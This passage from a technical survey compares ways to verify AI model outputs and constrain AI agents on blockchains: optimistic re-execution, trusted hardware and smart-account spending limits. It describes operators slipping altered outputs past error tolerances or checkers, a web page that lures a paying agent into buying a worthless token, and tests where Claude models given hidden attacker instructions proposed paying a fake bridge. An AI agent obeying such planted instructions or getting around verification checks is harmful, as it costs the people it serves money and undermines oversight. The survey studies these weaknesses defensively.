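*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) keeps floating-point numbers but fixes the order of addition. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so the paper's library, RepOps, can compute many entries at once on a graphics processor while always adding the terms within each entry in the same order.

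This makes the processor less efficient. On an A100, a data-centre processor, inference took 58 percent longer than with ordinary software for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 98 percent longer for one with 8 billion. On the older T4, the smaller model took 218 percent longer. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and a single graphics processor. Most commercial services use smaller, faster number formats, so switching to RepOps would slow them down by more than these percentages.

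In Verde, unlike in opML, a customer gives the same job to at least two providers and acts as referee if their answers differ. She gets the right answer as long as one provider is honest, but she always pays for at least two runs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two runs under RepOps take about as long as four ordinary ones.

Verde can also settle disputes about training. The providers save hashes of the model at intervals, find the first interval where they differ, and rerun it with more frequent hashes. With 20 intervals at each level, they rerun less than 6 percent of the training. They then find the first operation they disagree about, and the referee reruns only that operation, using about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model needs. Arun and colleagues leave an on-chain referee to future work because Ethereum has no floating-point arithmetic.

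### Allowing small differences

TAO allows honest runs to differ within measured limits. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of Nvidia graphics processor, and recorded how much the output of every operation varied between processors. They set the limits at three times the largest differences to leave a safety margin. The model's owner commits to these limits in advance, and during a dispute the challenger looks for the part of the network where the operator's values fall outside them.

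When only one operation is left, there are two ways to judge it. The first uses a theoretical bound on rounding error. If u is the largest relative error from rounding once (about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers), the worst-case error in a sum of n numbers is about n × u, relative to the total size of the terms. Rounding errors usually partly cancel, and if they are independent, the total error will almost always stay below 4√n × u. For 10,000 numbers, this bound is 25 times tighter than the worst-case one.

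Even the tighter bound is loose, with theoretical errors 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences for the language models tested. If the operator's output falls within the theoretical bound, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output also falls within the measured limits. The result then depends on most of the committee being honest.

Somebody has to measure these limits again when a new type of processor or a software update produces honest results outside them.

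### What an operator could hide

A dishonest operator could alter the results of thousands of operations, each within its permitted error, and try to make the small changes add up. Yao and colleagues simulated an operator that knew all the error limits and used gradient descent to steer the model towards a chosen wrong output.

Up to 2.4 percent of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded when only the theoretical bound applied, and up to 12.6 percent succeeded with the looser worst-case version of that bound. Under the measured limits, all 1,250 attacks on each of three models failed, even when the limits were three times as wide. The system raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, a service giving a million answers a day would face 3,000 mistaken disputes daily.

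The researchers chose the target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, which may have made the attacks harder than a real attacker's task. Even in the easiest group, the target's score was about 18 points below the winner's on average. The failed attacks still narrowed this gap by about 0.8 points, or 2 points with the wider limits. A shift of 0.8 points would overturn a choice where the leading token is about twice as likely as the runner-up, and 2 points would overturn a lead of about seven to one. The tests did not directly examine whether an operator can shift the runner-up's score by as much. An operator that can do this could wait for a borderline application and tip the decision.

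Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for breaking near-ties. But the operator could also nudge a score across the threshold for a near-tie. The lender could instead pay out only if "approve" leads by more than an operator could have added undetected. For every loan the contract pays, "approve" would then also have led in an honest run, though some good applicants would not get loans.

### Rerunning the answer in one pass

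A checker already has the full answer, so she can run it through the model in a single pass instead of generating it again. The same shortcut means that proving a whole answer takes less computation. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a checking network. A randomly chosen committee compares the model's intermediate values with the operator's, allowing for small rounding differences. To show that they did the work, the members commit to their own values before they learn which ones they must reveal.

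The paper estimates that checking takes about 1 percent as much work as inference. It divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, which gives 1 percent only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. In the main test, the prompt had 512 tokens and the answer 128, so the formula would give 80 percent. The formula also leaves out the work of processing the answer.

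The measured times are better evidence. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the checking pass took 33, or about 2.6 percent as long, although the text of the paper reports 0.78 percent. The total computation also depends on the number of checkers, since each uses a processor.

Wang and colleagues also simulated several kinds of cheating in their tests of VeriLLM, and the network caught more than 99.8 percent of each kind. In one attack, the operator uses a small model to write the answer, then runs the large model over it once to obtain genuine intermediate values. The checkers catch this by testing whether the large model would have picked the same tokens.

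The table compares the four systems with published measurements. The slowdowns have different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Largest model tested | Extra time without a dispute | Gas without a dispute | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agatha | VGG16, an image classifier | 3.0% on average | about 63,000 | up to about 1.8 million gas |
| Verde | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 98% | no on-chain version | referee reruns one operation |
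| TAO | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.3% | about 226,000 | 11 to 13 rounds; about 2 million gas; challenger's work equals 0.4 to 1.2 model runs |
| VeriLLM | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.6% for one checking pass | about 242,000 | 1 to 3 seconds to penalise a simulated attack |

For an undisputed answer, TAO and VeriLLM use about as much gas as a contract needs to check a compressed zero-knowledge proof. Compared with using such proofs, they save a great deal of computing but little or nothing in on-chain fees.

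### Waiting for a final result

The challenge window has to give a checker enough time to notice a result, rerun the model and get a transaction onto the ledger, even when the ledger is busy. Arbitrum and Optimism, two large rollups, have used windows of about a week. The loan applicant has to wait that long for her money. An agent that needs ten answers, each depending on the one before, has to wait through ten windows or risk having to undo its later steps, and some steps, such as a bank transfer or an email, can't be undone.

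Dishonest challengers can prolong the wait. Zheng and colleagues give this formula for Agatha's longest possible delay:

T_max = T_v + m × (d₁ × T₁ + d₂ × T₂)

T_v is the challenge window and m is the number of checkers. d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of rounds in the two phases, and T₁ and T₂ are the time limits per round. Suppose the window is one hour, and ten dishonest checkers each drag out eight rounds of ten minutes. The result takes 14 hours and 20 minutes to become final. Each dishonest checker loses a stake, but a rival lender might think the delay is worth the money.

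For a fee, an investor who has rerun the model and agrees with its answer could pay the applicant immediately and collect the money from the contract once the challenge window closes.

In 2024 Conway and colleagues argued that opML could deliver final results sooner than zero-knowledge proofs for large models. They cited a one-million-parameter model whose proof took 80 minutes. FlashProve now takes about a minute, before compression, for a short request to a far larger model, so few challenge windows would end sooner. Optimistic verification still takes much less computation and can handle longer texts.

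### What one honest checker needs

opML and Agatha need only one honest participant, either the operator or a checker. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50 percent chance of being dishonest, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one is honest. This assumes that the checkers are independent. If all ten belong to the same company, the chance is 50 percent. Arun and colleagues warn that even separate providers could fail together if they rent machines in the same data centre.

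Systems that rely on a majority vote need more honest checkers than systems that need only one. Suppose 40 percent of a large pool of checkers are dishonest and the system picks five at random. The chance that most of the five are dishonest is 32 percent, but the chance that all five are is only 1 percent. VeriLLM lets an operator appeal to a larger committee after an unfair rejection. But an operator has no reason to appeal when a dishonest committee accepts a false answer, so an honest checker would have to prove the error. VeriLLM proposes using a zero-knowledge proof for this.

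An honest checker also needs a stake, suitable hardware and a way to get her transactions onto the ledger before each deadline. She needs the model's weights and the input too, so the lender would have to share its credit model and the applicant would have to reveal her salary to strangers. The lender could admit only a few approved auditors, but that makes it less likely that at least one is both honest and paying attention. Conway and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof for the model's first layers so that checkers see only a scrambled version of the input, but acknowledge that this gives less privacy than a full proof.

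The published tests also give little evidence of whether anyone would check outputs in practice. Yao and colleagues ran their contracts on an Ethereum test network, and Zheng and colleagues used a simulation of Ethereum. The company Hyper Oracle, now called ORA, developed opML, and most of the researchers behind Verde work at another company, Gensyn, but neither paper reports any paid requests or real disputes.

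If a live service reported that it had never had a dispute, the reason might be that nobody had cheated or that nobody had checked. The service could find out by occasionally posting false answers, with its own money at stake, and counting how many the checkers caught.

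## Measurements: relying on trusted hardware

Optimistic verification works only if somebody is willing to rerun the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids the second run, because the processor that runs the model also signs a statement about what it ran. Running a model in a TEE is far faster than generating a cryptographic proof of its output, and it can keep the applicant's data private. But users have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken its guarantees several times since September 2025.

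### From the processor to the contract

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine, meaning a whole operating system with its programs, from the computer that hosts it. Intel's older SGX isolates a single program. Recent Nvidia graphics processors have a matching mode called confidential computing. If our lender's operator used such a machine, a loan decision would go roughly like this:

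1. The processor hashes the software as it starts. This hash is called the measurement. The lender's program contains a hash of the credit model's weights and refuses to load any others.
2. The program creates a pair of keys, and the processor signs a report that includes the public one. The applicant checks the report and encrypts her application with that key, so the operator cannot read it.
3. The program decrypts the application and runs the model. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host does not have.
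4. The processor signs a second report with the measurement, hashes of the application and the answer, and a one-time number that stops anyone from reusing an old report. The graphics processor supplies a report of its own.
5. The contract checks that the signature leads back to the chipmaker's certificate and that the measurement is on a list of approved programs. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes contracts that do this. The lender's contract then applies its other rules, such as the limit of 1,000 dollars.

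The check on the weights in step 1 is essential because the measurement covers the software present at the start, and a large model usually loads later. Without that check, an operator could get a valid report for the right program running the wrong model.

### Who has to be trusted

The chipmaker's certificate stands behind every report, so anyone who obtains a processor's signing key can write false ones.

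The host can always refuse to run the program, which is why TDX does not aim to guarantee availability, according to a security review by Google. The host also has physical access to the machine, and a government can order a cloud company to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

A measurement, like a zero-knowledge proof, does not show that the program is any good. Outsiders can match a hash to code they can read only if they have the source code and a way to build exactly the same program from it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google signs and publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential machines but not the source code. Customers can confirm that they have Google's firmware but cannot easily find out what it does.

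Finally, somebody has to approve updates. Whoever can edit the list of measurements can add a program that leaks applications. A list that nobody can edit avoids this problem but prevents the lender from fixing security holes found later.

### How much slower the model runs

The table shows how much throughput language models lose in confidential mode. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), and those for the newer B200 come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

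| Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| One B200 | Nemotron 3, 120 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1 to 32 requests at once, patched software | under 1% |
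| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once | 2.8 to 3.6% |

Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla, report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the figure for confidential mode instead of the one for ordinary mode. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token. The team recommends reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity. They had switched off Secure Boot, which checks a machine's start-up software, so the speeds were measured on a machine that was not fully secured.

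The B200 results vary so much because the slowdown comes mostly from communication, and software can avoid much of it. The graphics processor calculates about as fast as before, but each command it receives passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that a command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands for each round of tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Software that bundles the commands removes most of this delay, and larger batches spread it over more requests.

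When several graphics processors share a model, they must also encrypt the data they exchange. On eight B200s, the loss was about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens but only about 1 percent for answers of 2,048. A lender whose model reads a long application and writes one word should therefore expect a loss nearer the top of the range. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation or starting the machine takes.

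Two other studies found that the loss shrinks as batches and inputs grow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 4 to 8 percent on the H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Even the worst result in the table, a loss of 39 percent, means about 1.6 times as much processor time per answer, compared with about 72 times as much for FlashProve, the fast zero-knowledge prover from Anthropic and its partners.

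A small credit model may not need a graphics processor. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on ordinary Intel processors, and hardware protection reduced throughput by less than 10 percent when the model fitted on a single processor. For small batches of short requests, confidential graphics processors cost up to twice as much per token as the Intel processors, but the costs were equal at a batch size of 128. The Intel processors were also better protected, because the H100 graphics processor leaves its memory unencrypted.

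### Checking a report on-chain

According to the Ritual post, an Ethereum contract needs about 4 to 5 million gas to check an Intel report. At the gas prices that Alhaidari and colleagues assumed for their fraud detectors, this costs about 14 to 18 dollars. Checking a compressed zero-knowledge proof takes about a twentieth as much gas. An attestation is much cheaper to produce than a proof, but more expensive for a contract to check.

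Reports from Amazon's Nitro system take even more gas, about 63 million, which is slightly more than an Ethereum block can hold at the current limit. Unlike the other systems, Nitro does not encrypt memory, and customers rely on Amazon's own signature.

Most of the gas goes to processing certificates and signature formats that Ethereum was not designed to handle. A contract can save nearly all of it by checking one full report, storing the machine's public key, and then accepting ordinary signatures from that key. But if the chipmaker later revokes the machine's certificate, someone has to submit the revocation to the contract. Alternatively, an intermediary can check the reports off-chain and sign the result, which uses little gas but requires the lender to trust one more party.

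### Adding challenges and random proofs

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines attestation with the challenges and zero-knowledge proofs described in the previous sections. A user can act on an attested answer after about half a second, but for larger sums she waits until a challenge window has closed. The contract also requires a zero-knowledge proof for a random sample of answers. If an attacker steals a signing key and forges reports, the challenges and random proofs are meant to catch the false answers.

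Researchers at the company DGrid AI report 99 percent of the throughput of a centralised service and an extra cost of 7 cents per query. Both figures come from a simulation, and neither is well supported.

They assume that confidential mode makes each answer take about 15 percent longer, which alone would reduce throughput to 87 percent of normal. The 99 percent figure seems to reflect only the share of answers that aren't randomly selected for a proof.

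The 7 cents consist of 5 cents for publishing data and 2 cents for checking a signature, which they estimate takes 40,000 gas. At the same price per gas, checking a full Intel report would cost 2 to 2.50 dollars. The total also leaves out the cost of disputes, which they estimate at 2.50 dollars on average, and of the random proofs. The comparison with zero-knowledge proofs uses inconsistent prices. They price checking such a proof at 45 dollars, but the 350,000 gas they list for it would cost about 18 cents at the price they use for signatures.

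The random proofs deter cheating less than their stated rate of 1 percent suggests. The contract selects about one batch in 100 and then checks a single answer from it. If a batch contains 100 answers, a false one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. Without other checks, the stake needed to deter cheating for a gain of 100 dollars would rise from 9,900 dollars to about a million. Challengers could provide the missing deterrence by rerunning the model, but they need the question to do so. The design encrypts the question so that only the protected machine can read it, so the user may be the only person able to object.

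Chan and colleagues based the speed of the simulated H100s on Nvidia's published figures. Their simulation therefore cannot show how often real machines fail attestation, whether strangers would bother to check answers, or what a thief with a stolen key would try.

Chan and colleagues also compared their method with one used by some networks, in which a small judge model rates each answer without any check on which model wrote it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score highly with the judge, and it got 0.89, almost as high as the 0.91 of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model. Human raters gave the small model 0.52 and the large one 0.88. An operator could thus charge for the large model and run the small one, unless the network checked the model's identity.

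### What researchers have broken

The attacks in the table differ most in the access they require. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that TEE.fail required the attacker to handle the server. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only brief contact with the machine, but the attacker must also control its software. *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe attacks that need no physical access.

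| Attack | Disclosed | What it defeated | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, including its reports | Physical |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with effects on Nvidia's confidential mode | Physical |
| TDXRay | April 2026 | Privacy of data under Intel TDX | Control of the host's software |
| Mior | September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP, including its reports | Control of the host's software |
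| DDRop | September 2026 | Protections in Intel TDX, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and TDX reports | Brief physical access and control of the host's software |
| SKYFALL | 2026 | Privacy of data under AMD SEV-SNP | Privileged software |

WireTap and TEE.fail used equipment that cost about 1,000 dollars. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop's equipment cost under 200 dollars.

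In response to WireTap, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attackers with physical access, and that it did not plan to list the problem as a vulnerability. It advised users to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix.

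Intel updated its revocation lists to block forged reports from the TEE.fail team's demonstration, but this protects a contract only if someone keeps the contract's copy of the list current. Intel and AMD treat software attacks differently from physical attacks like TEE.fail. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that developers could prevent that leak by following its programming guidance, and AMD gave SKYFALL an official vulnerability number.

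Even when the attested hardware is genuine, the user may be connected to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently divert an attested connection to a compromised server. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

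### Open networks close their doors

Physical attacks are a particular problem for blockchain networks. Cloud customers can hope that guards and cameras keep attackers away from the servers, but when a network lets anyone join with their own machine, a dishonest operator has unlimited time alone with the hardware. Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, points out that a report looks identical whether the machine is in a data centre or a garage.

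The networks responded mainly by restricting who could take part. Secret Network used to be open to anyone. Its *Semi-Permissioned Model* explains that machines can now join freely only if they run on Microsoft's cloud, and others must be on an approved list. Phala, whose cloud service hosts programs in TEEs, shut down its SGX machines after WireTap and moved to Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode. TEE.fail then showed that TDX had a similar weakness. Flashbots made no changes because it already required operators of its block-building network to use approved clouds. According to the Ritual post, every network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them.

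These restrictions probably make the networks safer, but they also bring back much of the trust in large companies that the networks were supposed to remove. Intel has specified a way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would at least widen the choice of hosting companies, but the tools had not been released when the Ritual post appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud instead sends human witnesses to confirm where a machine is.

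Several live services host models or agents in this way. Phala offers confidential machines with graphics processors, which Ritual uses. ElizaOS, a toolkit for building AI agents, relies on Automata's contracts to check Intel reports. TEE.fail got a forged report past those contracts on a test network. Darkbloom, from Eigen Labs, runs models on people's Macs, where the operating system isolates the model without the hardware memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide. TEEs can also hold an agent's keys, which is part of what makes the agents discussed earlier hard to stop.

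Phala reported no evidence that anyone had used WireTap to compromise its network. By itself, this is only weak evidence that no attack occurred, because a forged report carries a genuine signature and would look normal in the records. Phala's stronger argument was that strangers could not add SGX machines to the network.

Adding operators also improves correctness but weakens privacy. As in optimistic verification, one honest operator out of ten is enough to catch a wrong answer. But all ten machines hold the applicant's data, so a leak from any of them exposes it. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent.

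### What the ledger adds

Confidential inference doesn't require a blockchain, and in 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design without one. In systems of this kind, prompts and model weights stay encrypted until a key service checks a machine's attestation and releases the keys to it. A lender and an applicant who both trust the company that runs the key service would gain little from a blockchain.

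A ledger is more useful when they don't want to depend on that company. The contract can hold a public list of approved programs and delay every update by a week, so users have time to inspect the new version or withdraw their money. It can also pay out automatically when it receives a valid report. Because the contract keeps its own records, it would still refuse a second loan if an operator restarted the protected machine from a copy saved before the applicant's first loan.

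However, the ledger does not make the report more reliable. Thousands of Ethereum nodes can check a forged report, and all will accept it if the signature is valid. An operator with a stolen signing key and 50 accounts could approve 50 loans of 1,000 dollars each and empty the lender's contract without breaking any of its rules.

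## Controlled tests: limits that a contract checks before an agent acts

A cap on total payments would have limited how much a thief with a stolen signing key could take from the lender's contract. Contracts can check many other things before they release money, and the checks work the same way whether the agent is careful, mistaken or under an attacker's control.

### What a smart account can check

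An ordinary Ethereum account carries out any transaction signed with its private key, so an agent that has the key can spend everything. A smart account's code can set further conditions on transactions. *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to use smart accounts without changing Ethereum's core rules, and the standard is now called ERC-4337. A later standard, EIP-7702, lets people link an existing ordinary account to a contract's code, as *Exploring the Power Consumption of ERC-4337 Bundling on Server Infrastructure* (2026) explains. The original key keeps full control of the account, so the owner still has to keep it away from the agent.

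The owner instead gives the agent a session key, a second key that the account accepts only for certain transactions. The table lists the usual rules.

| Rule | What it does | How misuse can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | Gives the agent limited powers that the owner can cancel | A thief who steals the key gets the same powers |
| Spending cap | Limits the total for a period | The thief stays just below the cap every day |
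| Permitted recipients | Blocks payments to all other addresses | A permitted contract passes the money on |
| Permitted functions | Allows, say, "swap" but not "change owner" | The agent calls "swap" with harmful inputs |
| Delay | Makes large payments wait so the owner can cancel them | The thief splits a large payment into small ones |
| Second signature | Requires approval from a person or another program | The second signer approves without looking |
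| Expiry | Disables the session key after a set date | The misuse happens before that date |
| Pause | Lets the owner stop all payments | The owner notices too late |

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a small company keeps $20,000 worth of crypto tokens in a smart account and has an agent pay its bills. The agent's session key can spend up to $500 a day. It can pay only a web-hosting company and an exchange contract, where the agent buys other tokens the company needs. Payments above $200 wait 24 hours, during which the owner can cancel them.

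The model reads an invoice and outputs "pay the hosting company 180 dollars". The payment then goes through these steps:

1. Software around the model turns the output into a "user operation", a message that names the account, the recipient, the amount and the highest acceptable fee. It signs the message with the session key.
2. A server called a bundler, which collects operations from many users, tests the operation and drops it if it would fail. Under Ethereum's *ERC-7769*, the bundler then returns an error code, such as −32503 if the operation's permitted time has run out.
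3. The bundler puts the operation into an ordinary transaction and sends it to EntryPoint, a contract that many smart accounts share.
4. EntryPoint calls the account's own checking function, which tests the signature, the expiry date, the recipient, the function and the day's total.
5. If every check passes, the account pays the 180 dollars and adds them to the day's total. Otherwise the money stays where it is.

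If the agent tried to pay 180 dollars to a stranger, an honest bundler would drop the operation at step 2. If a dishonest bundler forwarded it, it would still fail at step 4, which every node repeats. A payment of 450 dollars to the hosting company would pass the checks and then wait a day.

### The most a thief could take

If an attacker takes over the agent and the owner notices after three days, the account can lose at most 3 × 500 = 1,500 dollars, plus transaction fees unless the account caps those too. The attacker cannot use the session key to spend the other 18,500 dollars.

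The $1,500 figure assumes that the cap applies to any 24-hour period. If the total instead resets at midnight, a thief active from late Monday evening to late Thursday evening can use four daily allowances and take $2,000.

The delay does not reduce the loss, because the thief can send 200, 200 and 100 dollars each day and never trigger it. A better rule would delay everything beyond the first 200 dollars of the day. The owner could then cancel the last day's 300 dollars, reducing the loss to 1,200 dollars.

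The list of recipients stops the thief from paying himself directly, but he can use the exchange. Suppose he creates a worthless crypto token, offers it for sale there, and posts a web page recommending it. The agent reads the page and buys 200 dollars' worth. The trade obeys every rule: the session key is valid, the exchange is a permitted recipient, "swap" is a permitted function, 200 dollars is not above the threshold for a delay, and the day's total is below 500. The company is left with tokens it can never sell.

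The owner could add a list of crypto tokens that the agent may buy. That would stop this trade, but the agent could still buy a permitted token at a terrible price. To prevent that, the account has to check what it receives as well as what it pays.

### Five ways to connect an agent

Smart accounts are one of several ways to connect an agent to a ledger. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 papers, systems and standards and sorts the designs into five patterns, which differ in what the agent can do and what its users must rely on.

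| Pattern | What the agent does | What users have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | Reads the ledger and gives advice | Accurate data |
| Intent generation | Prepares transactions for a person to sign | A clear preview and an attentive person |
| Delegated execution | Signs within limits set by a smart account | Limits that are complete and free of bugs |
| Autonomous signing | Signs without approval, through a protected key service | The key service and its own checks |
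| Multi-agent workflow | Proposes, checks or executes, with other agents in the other roles | Agents that do not collude |

The company's agent follows the third pattern. According to Algithami, the pattern's main advantage is "bounded loss under compromise", because the limits hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely. However, the owner has to set the limits correctly. For example, a rule that lets the agent use a contract without restricting which functions it calls might let the agent approve someone else to make withdrawals later. A simple spending cap may not count this approval, because it moves no money at first.

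Under autonomous signing, the checks run on ordinary servers, so the agent can react faster and use more complicated rules. But users then depend on whoever runs those servers. In a multi-agent workflow, a quorum of agents has to approve each action, which works only if their mistakes are independent, as in Carlson's committee of AGIs.

### How many harmful transactions the rules block

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested several kinds of checks on the same 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 legitimate. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, the attacker gained money or took over the account's property. The harmful scenarios included payments to an attacker's address, fake exchanges and hidden transfers. The test account held about 1.85 million dollars.

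| Check | Harmful scenarios prevented | Legitimate scenarios passed | Attacker's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and value limits before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| The same, plus on-chain checks of the result | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The fixed list wrongly blocked legitimate trades on an exchange it did not include. Much of its success came from blocking attacks that used unknown contracts, so it would do worse against an attacker who used a permitted one.

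The system in the last row works in two stages. Suppose the agent wants to exchange 10,000 dollars of a dollar-pegged crypto token for ether, priced at 2,500 dollars each. A guard program simulates the trade and finds that the account would receive 3.97 ether. It sets a minimum of 3.93 ether, 1 percent below that. The guard then checks whether a trade at that minimum would obey the policy even if its price data were off by 0.5 percent. In the worst case, the account would give up 10,050 dollars and receive about 9,776, a loss of about 274. The policy permits a loss of 3 percent of the amount given up plus 25 dollars, or 326.50, so the guard signs the trade.

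In the second stage, the account makes the trade and compares its balances before and after. If it has received less than 3.93 ether, the whole transaction fails and the account gets its crypto tokens back.

The second stage matters because the ledger can change after the simulation. Another trader might push up the price just before the agent's purchase goes through, or someone might replace an exchange's code. Ghosh calls this "state drift" and tested 50 such scenarios. The simulation-based guard missed all 50. With the on-chain checks, the attacker gained nothing in any of them. Forty transactions failed on the ledger, and the other ten went through because the attacker could find no profitable trade within the limits.

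The agent, the tasks and the value limits stayed the same, so the on-chain checks account for the entire rise from 57.9 to 93.6 percent. But all 50 attacks depended on a change between the check and the execution, and nobody has measured how often that happens to real transactions.

The system checks the balance of whoever is being paid on-chain because an independent audit found a flaw in an earlier version. The flaw appears when an agent pays a supplier's bill in a crypto token whose owner can charge a fee on transfers. If the owner raises the fee after the guard's check, the supplier receives only 10 to 70 percent of the payment. The agent's account balance still changes as expected, so only a check of the supplier's balance reveals the shortfall. Without that check, the system prevented 86.4 percent of the harmful scenarios.

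The nine attacks that still succeeded drained the agent's funds slowly. The agent made 20 to 30 trades on the attacker's exchange and lost about 1.8 percent on each, within the permitted 3 percent. Each session also had a total loss limit of 5,000 dollars. Like the cap of 500 dollars a day, this limited the loss without preventing it. The attacker gained 4,530 to 4,760 dollars with the limit and 5,700 to 10,800 dollars without it.

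### How many legitimate transactions they block

The full system wrongly refused three of the 120 legitimate scenarios, all trades of over 100,000 dollars. These trades would have cost between 2.2 and 2.6 percent, but might have cost more than the policy allowed if the price data had been inaccurate.

Longer use produced more refusals. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random legitimate transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Four of the others would have failed even without the guard. The guard wrongly refused the remaining 13, or 6.5 percent of the total: nine because ordinary fees and price changes had used up the session's loss limit, and four because the trades were too large. When the simulation let exchange prices move away from the guard's fixed price data, only 155 passed.

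When harmful transactions are rare, even a guard with a low error rate can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's transactions is harmful and the main test's rates hold. Out of 100,000 transactions, the guard would block about 94 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,500 legitimate ones, so about 96 percent of the blocked transactions would be harmless. The guard would probably make far fewer false blocks for an agent that mostly pays small bills, because the trades it wrongly blocked in the main test were so large.

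Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the guard would stop attacks designed by others. The test also used simplified exchanges, and none of its scenarios replayed a real theft.

When a language model reviewed the transactions in a subset of 120 scenarios, it prevented 58.3 percent of the attacks, while the full system prevented 93.3 percent. Showing the model the simulation did not change its overall rate, but it became better at spotting a fake exchange and worse at spotting an exchange whose owner later replaced the code. Without the simulation, it approved two of five transactions with an exchange of the second kind. After seeing a clean simulation, it approved all five because it relied too much on the ledger's current state to predict its later state.

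Two Claude models also operated the account in 20 short trials, 12 of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed sending money to a fake version of a "bridge", a service that moves crypto tokens between ledgers. The guard refused because the account would have received nothing in return. It would have refused a genuine bridge for the same reason, unless the owner had put it on an approved list.

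### Requiring a proof for each action

An account can undo a bad trade because the trade and the check are part of the same transaction, but nobody can undo sending an email that contains a passport. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore requires the agent to prove before each action that it cannot break the agreed conditions.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits bookings to 2,000 euros, including fees. The agent can send the family's passport only to the consulate and can book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee. The agent can act only through the Airlock's tools.

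Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book another hotel for at most m euros. The Airlock works out the statement the agent must prove, which is that 900 + m ≤ 2,000 and the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent can prove this for a well-rated hotel at 1,100 euros but not at 1,101. If the agent submits a valid proof, the Airlock makes the booking. Otherwise, it makes no booking and returns an error message, and the agent can try something else.

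In general, let v be what the agent can see, i the input to a tool, and C(s) the statement that state s satisfies the contract. The tool comes with a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that the call could lead from state s to state s′. For every active state s that looks like v and satisfies C, the agent has to prove two things:

- there is at least one s′ such that D(i, s, s′)
- C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D(i, s, s′)

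The first condition rules out calls that the model does not cover. Such calls have no outcomes in the model, so they would trivially satisfy the second condition, that every outcome is safe. That condition covers every outcome the model allows, including states partway through the call and facts the agent cannot see.

Conditions can change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must also cover changes during a fixed number of the Airlock's control steps. These steps are routine checks that keep the contract in order between the agent's actions. The same kind of change made the simulation-based guard fail, but here the agent has to allow for it in advance.

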